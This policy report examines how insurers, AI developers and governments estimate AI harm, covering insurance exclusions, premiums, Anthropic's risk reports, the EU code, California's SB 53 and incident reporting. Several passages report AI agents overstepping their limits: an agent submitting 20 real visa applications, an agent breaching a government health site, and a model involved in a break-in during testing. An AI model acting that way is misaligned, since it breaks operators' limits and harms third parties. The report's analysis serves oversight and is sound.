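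An insurer that knows the average loss can still be ruined if it can't tell which customers are riskier. For example, half of its potential customers might be careful with AI and have expected losses of $5,000 a year, while the other half are careless and have expected losses of $15,000. The insurer charges everyone $10,000. The careful companies decide that this is too expensive and leave, which insurers call adverse selection. The insurer then collects $10,000 from each remaining customer and pays out an average of $15,000.

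Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying business insurance in six countries and found signs of adverse selection, the tendency of customers with higher risks to buy more insurance. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more willing than others to pay for cover. Insurance may also make customers less careful, which is known as moral hazard. An insurer can respond by requiring audits of the AI or limits on its use, but it then has to check that customers comply.

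A risk that fails some of these tests today may pass them later. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow terms and very low limits, and insurers broadened them as they gained experience. Jia and colleagues expect that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to study. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) gives a less hopeful outlook for the most important future risks, because the technology changes so quickly. Insurers will probably learn to price ordinary AI errors well before they can price disasters.

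### Why insurers exclude AI

More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some of them may be wrong. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes most insurers' policies as silent on AI, which leaves room for disputes when a customer makes a claim.

Other insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI explicitly. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO, a company that writes policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from general liability cover if they arise out of generative AI. A second removes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury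 and damage from a company's products or completed work.

A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until customers renewed their policies. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. The number of records doesn't measure how many businesses the exclusions affect or how much harm insurers expect from AI.

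These exclusions don't show that AI is especially dangerous. Most home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, but that doesn't mean one is likely. Insurers may exclude a risk because it is large, because it could affect everyone at once, because another policy covers it, or because studying it would cost more than they could earn from it. For example, an insurer that charges $2,000 for a liability policy might think that AI adds somewhere between $2 and $200 to the policy's expected claims. It might exclude AI rather than pay for the research needed to narrow that estimate.

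Insurers seem to have introduced the exclusions without having seen many claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, as saying there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns money by arranging insurance and has an interest in keeping cover broad, but it also sees claims from many insurers. The small number of claims so far could mean that the risk is low, that it is high and still growing, or that customers did not connect their losses to AI.

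Doyle warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI only changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate its part in the outcome from the other causes. This is the attribution problem again, and here an insurance payout depends on it. If a builder edits a safety notice that a chatbot drafted, and a worker misreads it and falls, the insurer and the builder could reasonably disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI. EconoFact gives the example of a cyberattack in which nobody can prove whether the attacker used AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

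### The companies that build the models

AI developers have struggled to buy as much insurance as they want. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not get enough cover for potential lawsuits. Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

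Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, as companies must before selling shares to the public in the United States. The company warned in it that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes this warning. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

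How much insurers can pay and how well they can price a risk are separate problems. A $10 trillion loss would be too large for them even if everyone agreed on its probability. Insurers could easily pay for a $10 million loss, but they may still not know what to charge for covering it. More data would help them set that price but would not increase the amount they can pay.

The prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list serious risks partly because investors can sue if they leave one out, so a warning may describe something the company considers very unlikely. But companies also want people to buy the shares, which gives them a reason to play down risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic does this, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company.

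Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, 87 times the copyright settlement, though the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Self-insurance on this scale could cover large lawsuits, but if a disaster cost more than the company owns, the victims or the government would have to bear the rest. Even a developer that estimated its own possible losses perfectly would therefore have little financial reason to estimate the largest harms to other people.

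Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. In effect, Anthropic insures those parties on terms that most insurers would refuse.

### Insurers that do sell AI cover

Some insurers see AI as a business opportunity. Jia and colleagues describe several policies that were on sale or in trials by October 2025:

| Insurer | What it covers | Tests and conditions |
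|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Financial losses when an AI system fails, for developers and users | Experts examine the system, and its error rate helps determine the price |
| Armilla, with backing from Lloyd's insurers | Legal costs and damages from AI errors, including false output, and some breaches of regulations | The AI must have performed worse than it should |
| PICC, a Chinese insurer | AI content that infringes copyright or portrait rights, or damages a reputation | The victim must first make a formal claim while the policy is in force |
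| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, use of data without permission, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Mainly for companies that build their own models, and not for deliberate or grossly negligent acts |

Jia and colleagues describe the cover available for generative AI as expensive and narrow, with low limits, but they don't give those limits in dollars. According to EconoFact, many of the new policies cover risks that older types of insurance may already have included.

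Munich Re's approach shows how an insurer can price some AI failures without a long history of claims. Part of its cover has something close to a parametric trigger: it pays when a measurement crosses an agreed threshold, without anyone having to sue first. In an invented example, a company uses AI to sort invoices, and the insurer finds 200 errors in a test of 10,000, an error rate of 2% with a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. The insurer agrees to pay $100,000 if the rate rises above 3% over the next 10,000 invoices.

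Bad luck alone would almost never push the rate that high, so the insurer is mainly covering the risk that the model or the invoices will change. It can set conditions, such as a new test after every update, and it knows that it will never pay more than $100,000. But the policy gives no estimate of the worst harm that a wrong invoice could cause.

Standard capability benchmarks are much less useful to insurers. The head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, explains in Rosanes's article that benchmarks measure what a model can do in controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether it will fail for many customers at once. Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks, which makes the scores a worse guide to reliability and could make different models more alike.

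Gallagher Re was particularly concerned about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, and argued that insurers can't meaningfully price a model that outsiders can't evaluate. Global Reinsurance notes that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its findings. However, these tests are meant to inform security decisions, and an underwriter would still want to know how often the model makes costly mistakes in ordinary work.

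The AI insurance market is small compared with the losses it might face. Jia and colleagues cite Deloitte's prediction that it could reach $4.7 billion a year by 2032. If AI policies covered all the losses from an event as costly as the November 2025 outage, the claims would use up one to three years of premiums at that level. This gives insurers a strong reason to keep coverage limits low.

### What a premium measures

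It is tempting to treat the price of AI insurance as the market's estimate of AI harm. But an insurer estimates only the claims it has agreed to pay, and the price has other parts too:

premium = expected claims under the policy + running costs + margin for uncertainty

Suppose a policy costs $30,000 a year and pays up to $1 million. The insurer might expect to pay $10,000 in claims, spend $5,000 on running the policy and add $15,000 because it doesn't trust its own estimate. The chance of a full claim would then be at most 1%, not the 3% a reader might infer from dividing the premium by the maximum payout.

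The margin an insurer adds for uncertainty can change even when the risk does not. If an underwriter thinks the chance of a $1 million claim is probably 0.5% but could be as high as 2%, a cautious insurer would charge $20,000 before costs. If better data later confirm the 0.5% figure, the price can fall to about $5,000. Somebody who saw only the prices might conclude that AI had become four times safer. An insurer may also underprice a new kind of policy to win customers, which would make the risk look smaller than it is.

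The policy limit has an even stronger effect when losses have a heavy tail. The cyber insurance claims described earlier fitted a Pareto law with an exponent of about 0.74. As an illustration, take that exponent and a minimum loss of $1,000. If the policy pays no more than $1 million for each event, the average payment is:

$1,000 × [1 + (1,000^0.26 − 1) / 0.26] ≈ $20,300

Raising the limit to $10 million increases the average payment to about $39,300. An insurer could price either policy correctly, even though the average loss without a limit is infinite. The limit makes the risk insurable by leaving the largest losses with the customer.

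Many other harms never reach an insurer. A person who ends a marriage on a chatbot's advice has no policy to claim on, and a voter who believes a fake video has no loss that an insurer would recognise. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to exclude deliberate uses of AI to defame or deceive people, so a company's policy would not pay for some of the harms that worry the public most. Insurers also usually set prices for one year at a time and can raise them or withdraw cover at renewal, so they can make money from AI policies every year without estimating the chance of a disaster in 2040.

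## Risk assessments by AI developers and governments

AI developers have much more information than insurers, including usage logs, full test results and access to unreleased models. Rules in the EU and California require the largest developers to assess some of the worst harms their models could cause, but neither requires a numerical probability. Anthropic's published conclusions describe risk in phrases such as "very low" and cover only a few kinds of catastrophe.

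### What the EU asks companies to estimate

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with severe harm. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

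Companies that sign the code agree to identify systemic risks, write scenarios for them, model how they could happen, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. These steps resemble what SaferAI does for cyberattacks, but the code allows estimates to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Acceptable formats include a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A company can meet the requirement to estimate probability without giving a number.

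The methods must be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and it defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best available. Neither definition specifies a method or a standard of accuracy. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI. Companies could disagree about whether simulations like SaferAI's are the forefront or are too unreliable to use.

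Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, rights and society. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The assessments would therefore leave out much everyday harm even if every company complied fully. For example, a wrong answer about a tax form would probably not meet the first condition, because a much older model could also give it.

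The code is stricter about evidence. By the time a company releases a model, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company must also explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It can withhold information from the AI Office only if national security law requires it to. The public gets a summary at most, so outsiders may never see the estimates, even if some are numerical.

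Signatories must also report serious incidents. If they learn that their model was involved in a death, they have ten days to report it. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate the causes and report any related pattern of near misses. The AI Office could use these reports to build the independent list of incidents that researchers lack, though it would cover only severe cases.

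### What counts as a catastrophe in California

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. People often summarise this as risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The definition is broader than that summary because it includes serious injuries, so 51 of them would be enough even if nobody died. It is much narrower in other ways, because the risk must be foreseeable and material, the model must materially contribute to the harm, and only property damage or loss counts towards the $1 billion.

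But the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would seem to fall outside the definition if criminals closely supervised the model throughout. So would 2,000 unrelated frauds that cost $1 million each, even though the total loss would be $2 billion.

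The law sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material. In a hypothetical example, one model has a 10% chance each year of contributing to an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.01% chance each year of contributing to an epidemic that kills 10 million. The expected number of deaths is six a year for the first model and 1,000 a year for the second. A developer that dismissed every risk below 1% as immaterial would report only the first risk.

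The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish their thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

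Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on these incidents that omits the companies' names. The reports may provide one of the first official counts of severe AI incidents.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through most of the steps of making a known pathogen. A risk threshold concerns how likely and how large a harm is, such as a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers have mostly relied on capability tests because these are relatively simple to run. The tests also avoid the uncertainty of estimating what will happen in the world.

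Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can give very different results. In an invented example, two companies have models that get the same score on a biology test. One company sells access only to laboratories it has checked, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone dangerous gets access. The other lets anyone download its model, which raises that chance to 20%. If someone dangerous with access has a one in 100 chance of carrying out a successful attack, the annual risk is one in 100,000 for the first model and one in 500 for the second. Both models are still on the same side of any capability threshold based on that test.

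Risk thresholds also let a government add up the public's total exposure. If ten companies each accept an independent one-in-1,000 annual risk of a catastrophe, society faces an annual risk of about one in 100. Caputo and colleagues point out that this total is currently hard to see because each company assesses its own systems in its own way. They add that, without regulation, companies also decide how much risk is acceptable.

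Leading practice in the nuclear and aviation industries is to seek numerical estimates of risk. Caputo and colleagues recommend the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because past attacks provide a baseline and small harms will probably appear before large ones. They don't recommend it for losing control of an AI system, where the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is difficult to estimate, or for damage to fundamental rights, which may be impossible to quantify. For such risks they would use detailed scenarios, and capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either.

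The EU's code requires companies to define their risk levels by what models can do, and allows them to add estimates of risk. Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. These forecasts could be useful because the AI Office will be able to compare them with what happens. But accurate forecasts of capabilities, such as when a model will pass a biology test, would not show that a company can predict harm, such as an epidemic.

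### What Anthropic has published

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that it runs only internally. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Main evidence or safeguards | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Tests for dangerous goals, internal monitoring and security controls | "Very low but not negligible" |
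| AI automates research and rapidly speeds up technical progress | Tests of long software tasks and monitoring of the model's research abilities | "Very low" |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, attempts to defeat them, and controls on who can bypass them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's judgement that the model could not yet help them enough | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

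Anthropic describes these risks as its priorities and says it addresses other concerns elsewhere. The ratings therefore leave out fraud, bad medical advice and most other harms in incident databases. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, which covers things such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It handles California's definition in separate documents, so a "very low" rating is not a claim that 51 serious injuries are very unlikely.

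For each risk, Anthropic considers how much its own systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The first can be small even when the second is large. If five companies already sold models that could help with a weapon, a sixth company's model might add almost nothing to the risk, and the same would apply to each of the other five.

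In its discussion of sabotage, Anthropic comes closest to quantifying the risk in a footnote, which gives the example of sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. The example describes how much damage sabotage could do but not how likely the sabotage is. A 50% rise could also mean an increase from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 10% to 15%, depending on the starting probability. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but the summary gives no figure for the costs or the benefits.

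The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also states its main claims in words. One of them is that severe and widespread misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these models each suggest it is "somewhat unlikely".

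Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each argument alone would move a reader from even odds to the corresponding figure. If the four arguments are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, it falls only to about 20%. A reader can't tell from "very unlikely" which figure is closer to what Anthropic believes.

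### What Anthropic did not know in February

The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of that model was involved in the January break-in described earlier, which the company found only in August. According to the office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

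The incident doesn't prove that the February rating was wrong, because breaking into a system during a misconfigured test is far less harmful than causing a global catastrophe. But Anthropic made its assessment without knowing about relevant evidence in its own records, and no outsider could have corrected it.

Anthropic has since raised the rating. Its technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. It's good that Anthropic responded to the evidence, but the size of the change is unclear. It could be a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, or from 1% to 2%, and a government might respond very differently to each.

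The August report also disclosed that 133 million contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters, a figure only the company could have supplied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this went on for eleven months. In February, Anthropic had listed such filters among its main protections against known biological weapons. The figure measures exposure, but it doesn't show how many of the chats, if any, involved dangerous requests.

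Outsiders can test the models that Anthropic sells but not the ones it keeps to itself. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Readers have to trust Anthropic about both the score and what it implies.

Even an accurate rating may soon be out of date. Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, but it only covered the period up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz considers a long delay at the current pace of progress. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

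### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also based their assessments on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and rated a model "high" or "critical" if it crossed the thresholds in one of these areas. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used thresholds called "critical capability levels". An assessment under either framework establishes whether a model has reached a threshold, but not how probable a disaster is.

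The companies' conclusions are hard to compare because the companies considered different levels of harm. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far above California's threshold but well below the destabilisation of global systems that Anthropic considered. A company that called its risk "moderate" could therefore have safer models than one that called its risk "low".

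### What outside reviewers can check

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports three times, with different results. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" rating, and criticised the rigour of the argument. The rating could still be correct, because METR was judging Anthropic's reasoning.

Outside reviewers may have little information to work with. The second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it. The reviewers say that it did neither and that they made only minor changes after its comments, but readers have to take their word for this.

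METR had much better access for the third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to say whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

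The two findings are compatible, because a capability threshold should give early warning, so a model can cross it while the risk remains low. However, Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. Companies may have good reasons to change a threshold as they learn more, but readers tracking the risk over time then have to work out whether the model or the threshold changed.

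METR has also assessed several companies together in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access so it could study the risks from AI agents that they use internally. Having the same reviewer makes the companies easier to compare, but the study covered only one kind of risk, and the companies chose to take part.

The EU's code gives outside evaluators a stronger position. A company must normally have independent experts test its model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. If the tested model is already on the market, the company usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous capability, but they don't require evaluators to estimate the probability of harm.

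California's law requires less. Large developers must publish their approach to using outside evaluators and report how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but they don't have to hire any.

Compulsory audits could uncover missing records or safeguards that an AI company had left switched off. But an audit of the company's controls wouldn't show how much harm its AI is likely to do, just as confirming that a bank followed its lending rules doesn't show how many borrowers will default.

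### Why national risk registers don't score AI

Governments already compare very different dangers in national risk registers. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register gave a pandemic the highest impact rating and a 5% to 25% chance of happening within five years. It did not rate the impact or likelihood of AI because it scored only acute risks (sudden emergencies), and the government classed AI as a chronic risk (a long-term problem that gradually does damage). In 2025, the government began publishing its analysis of chronic risks separately.

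British officials score a hazard by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimating its likelihood and impact. This works for a flood or a cyberattack on a gas network, but no single scenario can represent AI. AI could make a cyberattack, a biological attack or a financial crisis more likely, and a separate entry for AI in the risk register could count the same disaster twice. Officials could instead estimate how much AI raises the likelihood of each hazard already listed, but they would need the uplift figures that researchers are still struggling to produce.

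A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and the RAND Corporation's 2024 report considered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change. Scientists can use traces of past events to estimate how often asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but they cannot do this for AI.

Governments can partly make up for this by testing models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Those tests show what a model can do, but officials also need to know who is using it and what happens afterwards. Companies hold much of that information and may not share it voluntarily. A letter from one member of Congress can't compel a reply, and Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not answered a basic question about past failures.

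### Who holds what

Governments have the widest range of resources, because they hold long-running statistics on deaths, crime and fraud and can pass laws that force companies to disclose data. But those statistics seldom record whether AI was involved, and developers' logs rarely show what happened to the user.

| | Usage data | Harm data | Baselines | Methods | Power to compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
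| Developers | Detailed logs of their own services, but little on models that people download and run themselves | Complaints and signs of harm in conversations | Few, unless they run controlled trials | Capability tests, classifiers and monitoring | None over other companies, except through contracts |
| Firms that deploy AI | Records of their own use, often incomplete | Complaints and costs, often with no link to AI | Error rates from before they used AI, if they kept them | Internal checks and executives' estimates | Only through contracts with suppliers |
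| Governments | Lists of their own uses, and what companies report | Crime, health and court records, and reports of serious incidents in some places | Long-running statistics on many harms | Testing institutes, audits and risk registers | Yes, where the law provides it |
| Insurers | What customers disclose | Claims, of which there are few so far | Past claims on older types of insurance | Pricing models and inspections of customers' systems | Only as a condition of cover |
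| Academics | Public data and samples that companies share | Published cases, audits and experiments | Control groups and data from before AI | Statistics, risk models and expert elicitation | None |

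## What a credible estimate would require

Developers, insurers and governments each hold part of the information that an estimate needs, but nobody has combined it. Estimates of everyday losses mostly lack the kind of record-keeping and random checking that other industries have done for decades. The likelihood and scale of disasters that have never happened are harder to estimate, because better records of small failures provide little information about them.

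| Part of the estimate | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and units | Several competing definitions of an incident | One agreed definition, and a unit for each kind of harm |
| Exposure | Figures that a few developers choose to publish | Regular counts by type of use, and any count for models that people run themselves |
| Serious incidents | Reporting duties in the EU and a few American states | Reports of the many harms below the legal thresholds |
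| Near misses | A new voluntary channel to American agencies | Legal protection for companies that use it |
| Under-reporting | One-off studies | Regular audits of random samples |
| Attribution | Some controlled trials, and records from before AI | Comparison groups for most everyday uses |
| Frequent losses | Executives' estimates and a few insurance claims | Losses that outsiders can verify |
| The tail | Scenarios, risk models and expert forecasts | Past events to test them against |
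| Correlated losses | Rough market shares | A record of which organisations depend on which models |
| Published uncertainty | Intervals and scored forecasts in some research | A regular official forecast that somebody scores |

### Agreeing on what to count

In 2026 an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that it submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. An analyst could count this as 20 unauthorised actions, as one incident, or as nothing if only harmful events count.

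Three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary guidance in October that would probably settle this case. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

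These definitions are useful to engineers, but they only measure behaviour. An estimate of harm also has to record who was harmed and how much, in dollars, deaths or another stated unit.

### Exposure data without handing over the logs

Drug regulators can study private records without collecting them. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, the agency sends insurers and hospitals the same question, such as how many people who took a certain drug had a stroke within 30 days. Each one searches its own patients' records and returns only totals.

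Similarly, a statistical agency could send each AI developer the same classifier and the same list of uses, such as medical questions or legal advice. The developer would run the classifier on its own logs and return the number of conversations in each category. People would still have to check a random sample for false alarms, but the developer's staff could do this under supervision, so no transcript would leave the company.

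This would protect users' privacy better than it would protect trade secrets. If two companies handled nearly all medical conversations, each could subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies already handle this problem in industries with few firms by merging categories or withholding some figures. For AI, they might also have to publish a year late, which would matter more than in industries that change more slowly.

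The comparison with medicine doesn't hold for harms that appear after the conversation ends. An insurer that pays for a drug often also pays to treat a later stroke, so its records include both, but nobody has records that link a chatbot's tax advice to a fine two years later.

Developers also have no logs from models that people download and run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such models urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Surveys could give a rough count of the people who run these models for ordinary work, but they would probably miss criminal use.

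### What aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator since 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year describing their mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes anything that could identify them. In return for reporting, they get limited protection from penalties, though not for crimes or accidents.

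Gregory Allen proposes a national database of AI failures in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run the database, which would have two tracks. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would keep those reports out of lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Allen expects that once enough reports arrive, insurers could begin to estimate how often each kind of failure happens.

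Pilots choose what to report to aviation's confidential reporting system, so NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. Accident rates can be calculated because crashes are hard to hide, official investigators examine them, and airlines record their flight hours. A database of AI incidents would show insurers what can go wrong, but they would need exposure data and audits to learn how often it does.

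A pilot who reports a mistake mainly wants to keep their licence, which the regulator can promise, but an AI company may be more worried about lawsuits from the people it harmed. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, says that the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

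A law could stop lawyers from using the reports, but victims might then find it harder to prove what happened. Under American law, lawyers generally can't obtain the analysis of an error that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. An AI law could make a similar compromise by protecting a company's report to NIST but leaving the original logs open to the courts.

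For estimating harm, ordinary errors are a better place to start than security incidents, because they are frequent enough to produce usable statistics. Allen points out that a report of a security flaw can also help attackers, whereas a report that an AI system invented a medical code gives them almost nothing. Starting with security incidents, as McGregor suggests, may still be easier politically.

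Compulsory reporting can also miss incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. Voluntary notice can be slow. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health statistics site before emailing a public inbox.

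*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring companies to preserve certain data and having independent investigators examine the most serious cases. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress for a board that might take on some of those investigations.

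Two US efforts to require incident reporting would do little to count everyday harm. The White House task force said in October that companies must disclose incidents, but Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement specified no penalties. A separate bill described by PYMNTS would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents.

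### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation regulators also require that any single system failure that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". They interpret this as no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

European guidance explains the figure. In the past, there had been about one serious accident for every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally:

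(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Engineers estimate failure rates as low as one per billion flight hours by testing an aircraft's parts and combining the parts' failure rates in fault trees. Measuring such a rate in flight would take too long, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. The estimates therefore depend on the engineers' assumptions. For example, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a fault in one of the 737 MAX's flight-control systems. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

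An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods rely on analysts being able to identify most failures in advance, while language models are used in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

The figure doesn't transfer either, because a conversation is a very different unit from a flight hour. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could cause 36 catastrophes a year and still meet a limit of one per billion conversations. But regulators could set a limit the way aviation did, by deciding how much total harm is acceptable and dividing that amount among the possible causes.

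### Random audits and comparison groups

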